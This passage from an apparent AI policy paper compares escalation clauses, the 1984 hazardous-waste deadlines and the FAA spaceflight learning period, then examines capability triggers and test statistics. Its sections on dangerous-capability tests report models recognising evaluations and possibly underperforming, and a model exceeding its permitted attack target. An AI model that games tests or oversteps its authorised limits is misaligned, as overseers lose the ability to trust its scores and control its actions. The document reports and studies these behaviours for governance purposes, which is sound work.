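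### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal modeled a single vote, with no deals between voters and no uncertainty about what anyone wanted. They noted that legislatures offer more room to trade votes and make rival proposals. Congress departs from the model in ways that mostly hurt escalation.

Opponents can repeal the escalation clause in 2028 or 2029 instead of waiting until July 2030, and they can choose when to try. If the median legislator is usually at 6 but drops to 5 in a year without AI incidents, they can repeal it that year. Supporters have to keep their majority, or at least a blocking minority, until July 2030.

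Legislators also trade votes (logrolling) and combine unrelated measures in one bill. Suppose a gatekeeper adds the repeal of a testing law to a defence bill. Repeal moves the policy to 0, which is six steps from the median legislator's preferred level of 6. The default of 8 was only two steps away, so the median legislator loses four steps. But if the rest of the defence bill is worth five steps to that legislator, the package still passes. The gatekeeper then gets 0, whereas a separate vote under escalation could have brought the policy no lower than 4.

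Preferences can also move towards stronger regulation. After a serious incident, the median legislator might be at 8, and escalation would then take effect because no weaker proposal could pass. Under continuation, a gatekeeper could block stronger regulation by refusing to schedule a vote. Escalation is therefore most useful when public concern has risen but a few people can still block a bill.

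The Senate's 60-vote rule makes the default more durable, because the decisive senator on a bill to weaken the law may be closer to approval than the median senator. If that senator is at 7, a default of 8 is only one step away, so the gatekeeper can't win their vote for anything lower than 6. A President who wanted the stronger power could also veto its repeal. But the Senate rule would make lapse just as durable a default, because a bill to renew an expiring law also needs 60 votes, and a programme with majority support can lapse for lack of them.

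### The hazardous waste deadlines of 1984

American environmental law has a well-known example of a harsh default that worked, the *statutory hammer*. This is a strict rule that takes effect on a set date unless the agency has issued its own rule by then. Because the agency can stop it without asking Congress, a hammer is a remedy for a slow agency more than for a deadlocked legislature.

Congress turned to hammers after ordinary deadlines had failed. In 1976 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. EPA missed the deadline, citizens sued, and the agency issued the rules under court order between 1980 and 1982 (Hill 1991, *An Overview of RCRA*). Its leaders then became caught up in a scandal over mismanagement and political favouritism. By 1984 Congress no longer trusted EPA to act and amended the law to impose 72 deadlines, 58 of them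 within two and a half years.

The most important deadlines concerned dumping hazardous waste on or under land. On each date the law banned the practice for another group of wastes. EPA could keep land disposal available by setting a treatment standard, because waste that met the standard could still go to a landfill. If EPA had set no standard, even carefully treated waste would fall under the full ban. The U.S. Code gives the dates in months from 8 November 1984:

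| Date | Wastes | If EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Full ban |
| July 1987 | Liquids with high levels of cyanide, metals or PCBs, strong acids, and some chlorinated and similar compounds | Full ban |
| August 1988 | First third of the other listed wastes | Restrictions |
| June 1989 | Second third | Restrictions |
| May 1990 | All remaining wastes | Full ban |

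Lawyers called the restrictions of 1988 and 1989 "soft hammers". A company could still put the waste in a landfill or pond, but only one that met the technical requirements for new facilities, such as double liners. The company also had to certify that it had looked for treatment capacity and found no practical alternative. These conditions lasted until EPA set a standard or the "hard hammer" banned the waste outright in May 1990. EPA had to deal with the most dangerous and plentiful wastes first.

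Hill, who worked in EPA's legal office, writes that the agency issued all of the treatment standards on time. EPA (1990) announced the last of the five rules on 8 May 1990, the day the hard hammer would have taken effect.

The same law also gave EPA deadlines without a hammer for the same kind of work. For wastes that EPA identified as hazardous after 1984, Congress required a treatment standard within six months, but nothing happened automatically if the agency was late. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* reports that the agency missed those deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA agreed to a new schedule. That suit and another one led to four more rules between 1991 and 1998.

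This is good evidence that hammers change an agency's priorities, but weaker evidence that they increase its total output. EPA may have been late with the new wastes because its staff were busy with the old ones. A review by GAO, the congressional audit office, found only limited progress in identifying hazardous waste, getting companies to comply and reducing the amount they produced. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* called for a strategy with clear priorities, and in 1990 EPA accepted that it needed one. If only some of a testing agency's tasks had hammers, it would probably neglect the others.

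The soft hammers seem to have had less effect than the hard one. EPA should have dealt with two-thirds of the listed wastes by June 1989. Yet the final rule of May 1990 covered 349 listed wastes, and Hill's figures imply that only about 370 were on the lists at the end of that year. Some of the 349 may already have had standards that the rule revised, but EPA still seems to have left much of the work until the deadline backed by a total ban.

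#### The cost in quality

The final rule covered *characteristic* wastes, which count as hazardous because they burn, corrode, explode or release poisons in a test, rather than because EPA has listed them. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, sued over the rule. The court ruled that treatment must also deal with other dangerous substances that such waste might contain, and EPA had to reconsider its standards. Congress later exempted some characteristic wastes that companies treat in regulated water systems.

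It is hard to say how much of this was due to haste, because the legal question was difficult and EPA might have lost even after ten years of study. The agency did acknowledge in 1990 that it had relied on the information available and would revise the standards as new data came in. A court had earlier upheld its general approach of basing standards on the best demonstrated technology, but told it to explain the choice more fully. GAO later reported that the rules had prevented further contamination from working factories but could hinder the cleanup of old sites. Overall, the hammers produced workable rules that took years to fix.

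A hammer can also change who has influence over a rule. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, studied a hammer in a food-labelling law. The deadline pushed officials to settle the main issues and strengthened the agency against both the companies it regulated and others in the executive branch. An AI agency might need that help under a President opposed to regulation. If White House officials delayed a rule, the hammer would bring a stricter one into effect.

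Under the July FRONTIER Act, slow licensing of verification organisations would leave the largest developers free of the assessment duty. A statutory hammer would instead start some version of the duty on a fixed date, giving developers a reason to want the licensing rules finished.

### The spaceflight date that kept moving

Commercial human spaceflight has a default much closer to an escalation clause in a testing law, and its record is far worse. In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but barred it from proposing most passenger safety rules for eight years. The industry calls this period the learning period. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The FAA was supposed to be free to require more once the learning period ended.

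It was due to end on 1 October 2012, but Congress has postponed the end date at least seven times. Most of the dates below come from *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's research staff. The postponement to January 2025 comes from an earlier update by the Service (2024).

| Law | New end date |
|---|---|
| FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
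| Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| Stopgap spending law, autumn 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2023, Part II | 9 March 2024 |
| Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| A further extension in 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| Annual defence bill, December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

At least five of these postponements were part of larger bills. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) noted that one was in the law that kept the federal government from shutting down. SpaceNews reported that the defence bill also extended the government's promise to cover very large damage claims against launch companies. To vote against a postponement in these bills, a member who wanted passenger safety rules would have had to vote against funding the government or authorising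 the military. The basic model does not account for such packages, which seem to have decided the outcome here.

With the 2015 postponement, Congress asked the FAA for reports on the industry's voluntary standards, on measures of readiness and on a plan for moving to a new safety system. It also required an independent assessment, which the RAND Corporation carried out. Both RAND and the FAA concluded in 2023 that the learning period should end. Congress extended it for three more years anyway, and the 2024 law did not ask for any new reports.

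The 2004 law also had an early trigger. If a design or practice causes a serious or fatal injury, or contributes to an event with a high risk of one, the FAA can write rules about it without waiting for the end date. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the only event up to May 2025 that met the condition. The trigger allowed the FAA to issue new rules but did not require it to, and the FAA issued none. The board that investigated the crash had not recommended any.

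As of 17 November 2026, the limit still ran to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page. Congress can extend it again. No passenger or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight. Before the latest extension, the FAA expected to need about three and a half years to issue rules after receiving its industry panel's advice. If the limit ends and that period starts in January 2028, the rules would arrive in mid-2031, almost 27 years after the original law.

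One bill that the U.S. Congress did not enact would have replaced the ban's end date with a set of conditions. The first was that officials had decided every launch application from the previous two years within the legal time limits. Read literally, this condition could have kept the ban in place forever after a single late decision, because the agency could not have gone back and met the missed deadline. A law that makes the end of a ban depend on readiness should therefore also set a final date.

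### Why one set of dates held

The waste deadlines held but the spaceflight date didn't, probably in large part because different institutions had the power to prevent the default. A chemical company facing the ban of May 1990 needed a treatment standard, which EPA could supply. A space company facing the end of the learning period was better off with no rules, and only Congress could extend the period. Congress was also angry in 1984 with an agency that had failed to regulate, whereas in 2004 it wanted to protect a young industry.

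An escalation clause in an AI testing law would be more like the spaceflight case, because the few frontier developers have a great deal at stake and could keep an approval power from taking effect by persuading Congress to postpone it. Some might not try. Anthropic has asked for a power to block dangerous releases, and a split in the industry would make postponement harder. But a drafter should assume that someone will try to attach a postponement to a spending or defence bill.

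Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Under its proposal, the duties would have applied once the standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU agreed to a postponement before the original date arrived.

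This was a milder case than spaceflight, because the EU was postponing duties it had already defined in detail and the proposal set firm limits on the delay. But the EU postponed them because preparations ran late and moving the date was easier than enforcing the duties without the standards. The same could easily happen in the United States. EPA had no power to move its own deadlines in this way.

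### The objection to automatic escalation

The spaceflight industry has made the main argument against escalation by date. A senior SpaceX executive told the Senate in 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and slow the development of safer technology. The companies on the FAA's advisory committee agreed unanimously that the learning period was crucial. The committee thought the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine, which it said could take decades. In April 2025, an industry panel likewise found no urgent need for a new safety system.

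For AI, the objection is that investors may hesitate to pay for a large training run if officials could refuse to let the company sell the resulting model. The government might also acquire approval power in 2030 without knowing how to use it, so officials would either approve everything or hold up harmless models.

The waste law shows that automatic rules can be expensive. EPA estimated that complying with the final rule alone would cost $350 million to $440 million a year. Hill reports that another provision of the 1984 amendments, which gave existing waste ponds four years to install liners and monitoring, closed over 90% of them, so pond owners had good reason to worry about the deadline. Because Congress had meant to make land disposal harder, these effects are not evidence of a mistake.

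Supporters of escalation can reply that a date known years ahead is easier to plan for than an emergency order after a disaster. The Congressional Research Service notes that some stakeholders in the spaceflight debate likewise prefer rules prepared methodically to rules rushed out after an accident. But this argument depends on the date staying fixed. Congress moved the spaceflight deadline five times in about fifteen months from the autumn of 2023, so no investor could have planned around it.

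The evidence from spaceflight on readiness favours escalation. RAND did not find that the learning period itself had helped the industry develop standards. The FAA argued that the absence of rules may have partly explained the slow progress, since companies had no requirements to write standards for. The industry panel replied that progress was slow because the industry had barely grown, which is a fair point given that there had been 51 licensed or permitted crewed missions by May 2025. It would be a weak excuse in AI, where testers get new models to examine every few months.

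The objection about unready rules is harder to dismiss for AI, because AI safeguards are less settled than waste treatment was. When Congress threatened to ban untreated waste, EPA could base its standards on incineration and other existing treatments. EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and for up to another year for a single facility that had contracted to build or obtain it. If officials could approve an AI model only after showing it was safe, an escalation clause might stop releases for a long time, and Congress would probably repeal it.

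A drafter can reduce this risk by choosing a less drastic default. For instance, if the Commerce Department had issued no release standards by July 2030, a developer could still release a covered model as long as an outside auditor certified that the developer had adopted the safeguards CAISI recommended. The Secretary could postpone the requirement once, for up to a year, and would have to publish the reasons. On the earlier scale this might be a 5 or a 6, close enough to the median legislator that a hostile gatekeeper would gain little by offering something weaker. The drawback is that officials could tolerate such a default. EPA seems to have left much of its work until the hard hammer was about to take effect, and a Commerce Department facing only a soft hammer might never write the standards.

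## Defining the capability that sets off a trigger

A capability trigger depends on how dangerous AI models have become, while an escalation date arrives regardless. This makes the trigger fairer to developers but harder to write. The invented clause about models that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon doesn't specify what CAISI should measure, how high a result is too high, who decides if the developer disputes the finding, or what happens when the test goes out of date.

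### What to measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics and policy experts wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple rule. The rule compares some quantity with a set value, and anyone above the value faces more scrutiny. The report warns that such rules favour whatever people can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk. A drafter has five main indicators to choose from:

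| Indicator | What it detects | How early | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a training run | Before training | Split the run, or train on a stronger model's outputs |
| Developer size | Revenue and spending | Before training | Move the work into a smaller company |
| Dangerous-capability tests | A particular skill, under test conditions | After training, before release | Submit an early version, or test it with poor tools |
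| Expert findings | Any danger the experts recognise, including one with no test | Before release, if they have access | Withhold information, or lobby over who sits on the panel |
| Incidents | Harm or a near miss | Usually after release | Fail to report it, or blame the user |

#### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold can apply before a dangerous model exists. But the training computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls about tenfold a year, though the estimate is rough, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold, although averaging the same data differently gives sixteenfold.

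Suppose that when a law passes, producing a dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ operations, which is also the law's threshold. On Epoch's central estimate, a developer could produce the same skill a year later with a tenth of the computation, well below the threshold. That tenfold drop would take a little over three years at the slow end of Epoch's range and about seven months at the fast end.

These figures may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to a few improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, instead helps small developers catch up. In an early case mentioned in Epoch's essay, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's performance using 3% of the computation.

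A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because leading developers keep building bigger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had noted in February that a review of the threshold was among the European Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing dangerous ones that need less computation.

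Training compute also leaves out the computation a company uses to run a model, which can improve the model's answers considerably. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attached a duty to this computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of the weakening link between training compute and capability. OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet it performs better on a range of tests. Enforcement is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

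Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which models CAISI should test, but a poor one for deciding which the government may refuse. The EU AI Act makes roughly this division. Under Article 51, the criterion is "high impact capabilities", and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them.

#### Developer size

Revenue and spending are easy to audit and show whether a company can afford to comply, but they are a poor guide to what its model can do. The California report calls thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how falling compute needs could allow dangerous models to be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors. A threshold based on revenue or spending would exempt the owners of those clusters. Such a threshold makes sense for reducing paperwork, but it shouldn't limit an emergency power.

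#### Incidents

An incident is the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, but it usually comes too late to inform the release decision. Bank regulators have a similar problem with capital levels, which often fall only after a bank is in serious trouble.

Reporting is also unreliable. The California report cites low compliance even with mandatory reporting systems, such as those for reactions to vaccines, and suggests that they work best where companies and regulators both want the risk fixed. If reporting an incident could block a developer's next release, the developer would have a strong reason not to report it. Some incidents do become public. By September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) carried a video about an AI hacking incident revealed by Anthropic, and called it the fourth of its kind. But developers now volunteer such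 incidents with no legal penalty attached, so these disclosures are weak evidence that they would keep reporting under a trigger.

Incidents may be more useful as a source of new tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A law could require CAISI to build a new test after every serious incident, for instance within 90 days.

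#### Expert findings

Experts can respond to a danger that nobody thought to write a test for. In the EU, an alert from a scientific panel can prompt the European Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The record of expert judgment about AI is not reassuring. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Within fourteen months, AI systems had solved every problem at least once. Epoch AI was making a forecast, which is harder than judging a finished model, but the example is still a good reason to require experts to give their evidence so that others can check it.

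#### Dangerous-capability tests

Only a test measures the dangerous skill itself before release, so most serious proposals for a capability trigger rely on tests. Their main weakness is that they can easily understate what a model can do. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call *elicitation*, by giving it suitable tools, enough time and clear instructions. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the elicitation was poor.

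A model's test score can depend heavily on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The foundation that runs the test recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Whether the model set off a trigger at 80% would have depended on which software the law specified. OpenAI publicised the higher figure, but it would have an incentive to defend the lower one if a high score could block a release.

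The choice of test matters just as much. OpenAI reports that the same model, run without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. If a law had set its trigger at "50% on a recognised test of exploit development", the model would have met it on ExploitBench but not on ExploitGym.

Models can also often detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from real use to some degree. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

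Both of those examples concern how a model chooses to behave. The narrower problem for a capability trigger is that a model may do worse on a test than it could, and there is less evidence on how common that is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Recognising a test may therefore rarely change a model's score, but it can make a careful tester unwilling to rely on that score.

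### How high to set it

Even a perfectly designed test has a margin of error, and a legal trigger turns that margin into wrong decisions. Suppose the trigger is success on 50% of 100 tasks. A model's true rate is the share it would solve if testers had an endless supply of similar tasks. A model with a true rate of 45% shouldn't set off the trigger, but it might get lucky. The standard deviation of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

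√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The trigger is 5 points above the model's true rate, or one standard deviation. Chance pushes a score at least that far above the true rate about 16% of the time. By the same calculation, a model with a true rate of 55% falls short of 50%, and escapes, about 16% of the time. (These figures use the normal approximation. If exactly 50 successes are enough, the exact values are 18% for the false alarm and 13% for the miss.)

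A drafter might try to reduce the errors by requiring two independent tests of 100 tasks each. Each test has a 0.157 chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a dangerous model. If a model must reach 50% on both tests to set off the trigger, the probability of a false alarm falls to 0.157 × 0.157 ≈ 0.025, but the probability of missing a dangerous model rises to 1 − (0.843 × 0.843) ≈ 0.29. If reaching 50% on either test is enough, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.29 and the probability of a miss is about 0.025.

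| Rule | False alarm (true rate 45%) | Miss (true rate 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 100 tasks | 16% | 16% |
| Both of two tests must reach 50% | 2.5% | 29% |
| Either of two tests is enough | 29% | 2.5% |
| The same 200 tasks counted as one test | 8% | 8% |

Requiring two tests to agree before the trigger is set off gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, while letting either test suffice gives it to the public. Pooling the tasks into one longer test reduces both false triggers and missed ones, so a drafter who doesn't want to favour either side should require that instead of a separate second test.

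The law can also state the burden of proof directly. Suppose it requires 95% confidence. The model must solve at least 59 of the 100 tasks if CAISI has to show that its true rate is above 50%, and no more than 41 if the developer has to show that the rate is below 50%. For any score from 42 to 58, whoever bears the burden loses. A drafter could require more testing for models in that range, because with 1,000 tasks the chance of either error in the example falls below 0.1%.

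Retesting needs a limit, however. If a developer can resubmit a model and a single score under 50% is enough to avoid the trigger, a model with a true rate of 55% has a 40% chance of avoiding it within three attempts. The law should either combine the scores from all attempts or count only a fixed number of attempts.

Good tasks are expensive to produce, so real tests are often small. Tier 4 of FrontierMath had 48 private problems when GPT-5.4 Pro took it. Epoch AI had shared 28 of them with OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, and withheld the other 20. The model solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that even this gap was not statistically significant. Earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro that both scored 13% but solved partly different problems.

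Adding tasks also doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks with good tools, but testers used poor ones that let it solve only 45%, a test of 100 tasks would miss the capability about 84% of the time, and a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it almost always. A second test wouldn't help much if its testers used the same poor tools, since the calculation above assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Spending on skilled testers may therefore improve accuracy more than spending on extra tasks.

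### Keeping the measure current

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a named test can become outdated, though mathematics would be an odd trigger for an AI safety law. The top score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

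The two scores come from different versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed another 7. Errors in a test can make a trigger impossible to reach, because a grader with a wrong answer key will mark a correct solution as wrong. If Congress had put the original version into a statute with a 90% trigger, a model could have solved every sound problem and still fallen short.

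A test is saturated when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. This matters less for a trigger than for research, because a trigger only has to show whether a model has passed a threshold, not which model is best. If a score of 50% really marks the ability to help a novice build a weapon, and every new model scores 98%, the test still correctly shows that they are all dangerous. A saturated test can fail as a trigger if developers have trained on similar tasks, so that a high score no longer indicates the real skill, or if the law also sets a higher threshold that the test can't measure.

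Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to replace tests without losing the threshold. They put the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. In their formula,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

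The formula also explains why tests become obsolete so fast. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a test with an α of 4 (an invented figure), a model scores 10% if its capability is 0.55 units below the test's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 90% if its capability is 0.55 units above. At that rate of progress, the best models' score would rise from 10% to 90% in two years.

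With a scale like this, a law could set the trigger at a certain level of capability, and the agency could replace tests as they stopped being useful. But a single number hides uneven skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest score on Epoch's overall index, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but scores lower in software engineering, 164 against 167. A model could be ordinary overall and exceptional at biology, so a legal scale would have to cover one dangerous skill at a time. There may be too few good tests in each field to build one.

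Whatever method the agency uses, it has to reset the threshold when it replaces the test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Epoch's successor to Tier 4, which consists of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the four other models scored zero. An agency that moved from Tier 4 to this test and kept a trigger of 50% would have replaced a condition that every leading model met with one that none met. An official who disliked the trigger could do that on purpose. The law should therefore keep the old test in force until the agency has run the same models on both tests and published the comparison.

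### Statute, agency rule or secret test

If Congress writes the test into the statute, developers know which test applies and no official can quietly weaken it, but only Congress can fix it. FrontierMath needed a major revision within a year of Tier 4's launch, and few statutes get amended that fast. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, leaves open which threshold a law uses but requires that someone be able to change it.

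An agency can update a test in months, but the slow progress on the EU's compute threshold suggests that it may not use that power. A recital in the AI Act (recitals explain a law's aims) says the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability, but sets no date. A drafter could borrow from the hazardous waste law and add a consequence for delay. For example, an outdated test could stay in force with a lower passing score until the agency replaces it.

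A strong argument for secrecy is that developers can't prepare a model for a test they haven't seen. For biological weapons, the tasks themselves may also be dangerous to publish. But the current federal framework under Executive Order 14409 keeps far more than the tasks secret. When the administration finished it in August 2026, the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, criticised the secrecy, and by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secret framework favours the large companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, who were mostly left out of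 the preview.

Keeping a test secret also makes its errors harder to find. According to the Sina report, Epoch began its review after OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Those errors might have lasted longer if no developer had been able to see some of the problems. Epoch has adopted a useful compromise. It publishes the method and a few sample problems, shares some of the rest, and holds back enough to check whether access has inflated the scores.

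A testing law would probably work best if the statute defined the dangerous capability and the burden of proof, and the agency chose the test and published its method and passing score. Only the test tasks would stay secret, and a few outsiders with security clearance could check them for errors.

### Borrowing the developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for stronger security and deployment controls (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Congress could turn these into law by requiring each company to obey its own framework, or by copying the thresholds into a common rule.

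Both ideas have some appeal. People who know the models well wrote the frameworks, and a company can hardly call a threshold absurd after publishing it. The frameworks also describe dangers instead of naming a test, so they don't become outdated when a benchmark does. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had a threshold for models that give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's had one for models that significantly help people with a similar background make and use such weapons.

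Those two sentences are close in meaning, but "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed value, and the company decides what they require. That is tolerable when reaching the threshold leads the company to tighten its own safeguards. If it allowed the government to refuse a release, every developer would have a reason to rewrite its threshold more narrowly. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Binding each company to its own text would also penalise the company with the strictest limits.

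A common rule avoids this, and the frameworks are a good source of wording for it. They also contain a precedent on the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but it applied its stronger safeguards because it could not rule that out. This is like the developer in the earlier example accepting the burden of proof for scores between 42 and 58. A company that takes that position voluntarily might still resist it in a law, where doubt could block a release instead of leading to tighter safeguards.

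### When the tester and the developer disagree

Suppose CAISI reports that a model solved 57% of the tasks, but the developer measured 44% in its own test. If the developer's result prevailed, the developer could decide whether the trigger is set off, but nobody could correct CAISI for grading the answers badly or wanting a particular outcome if its result always prevailed.

The current federal arrangement is close to the second position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose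 models they would assess, but they work under Defense Department contracts, so a company in a dispute with that department, as Anthropic has been, might not regard them as neutral.

Logic can settle part of the disagreement. A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with a poor set-up. The higher of two honest results is therefore usually the better guide, unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. However, taking the highest of many results raises the rate of false alarms, as the example of two tests showed. To control for luck, testers could find the set-up that produces the model's best results, then use it once more on fresh tasks and count only the new result.

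A workable procedure might look like this:

1. CAISI gives the developer its score, its method and a sample of the graded answers.
2. The developer has 14 days to point out errors or propose a better set-up.
3. An assessor that neither side pays directly runs the best available set-up on fresh tasks.
4. The Secretary of Commerce makes the finding by a fixed date and publishes the reasons, leaving out dangerous details.

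The Secretary should make the decision because refusing a release involves more than measurement, and an elected government should answer for it. In practice, the Secretary would have limited freedom to contradict the assessor's result, because such a finding would be hard to defend in court.

The assessor may also be unable to reach a conclusion, like the evaluator who suspected that the model had recognised the test. Treating this as no finding would mean that a model that recognises tests doesn't set off the trigger, while treating it as a positive finding would penalise developers for a trait that seems to grow with model size. A better rule would extend the deadline once and require the developer to let testers examine the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who adjusted that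 activity so that a model behaved during a test as it did with real users. They had trained the model to behave differently in tests, so the method may work less well on a model that learned to do so by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an access-only law has to secure that access from the start if a later trigger will depend on it.

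## Attaching a power or duty to the trigger

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce has followed that procedure and found that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The law must also specify what happens next. It can stop the release automatically, require the Secretary to act, allow the Secretary to act, or make Congress vote.

### Four consequences

An *automatic* consequence follows from the finding alone:

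> From the day the Secretary publishes the finding, nobody may release the model until the Secretary certifies that its safeguards prevent the use described in the finding.

A *compulsory* consequence gives an official a duty:

> Within 30 days of the finding, the Secretary must issue an order that forbids release of the model or sets conditions for it.

A *permissive* consequence gives the official a choice:

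> After the finding, the Secretary may forbid release of the model for up to 90 days.

A *forced vote* leaves the decision to the legislature:

> Within 15 days of the finding, the Secretary must send Congress a joint resolution to forbid release of the model. Each chamber must vote on it within 20 session days.

These options differ mainly in how many people can prevent the consequence by doing nothing. Under the automatic clause, the Secretary can avoid it only by not making the finding. Under the compulsory clause, the Secretary can also fail to issue the order, though a court might compel it. Under the permissive clause, the Secretary can decline to issue it. With a forced vote, the consequence follows only if the Secretary, both chambers and usually the President act.

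The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act is permissive. The early trigger in the spaceflight law was also permissive, and the FAA did not use it after the one crash that met its conditions. One crash is weak evidence, but banking law has a much larger record of compulsory and permissive powers side by side.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let failing banks stay open too long, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left for its owners after paying its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures their deposits.

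The law puts every bank into one of five categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios that applied during the financial crisis, and the U.S. Code lists the consequences:

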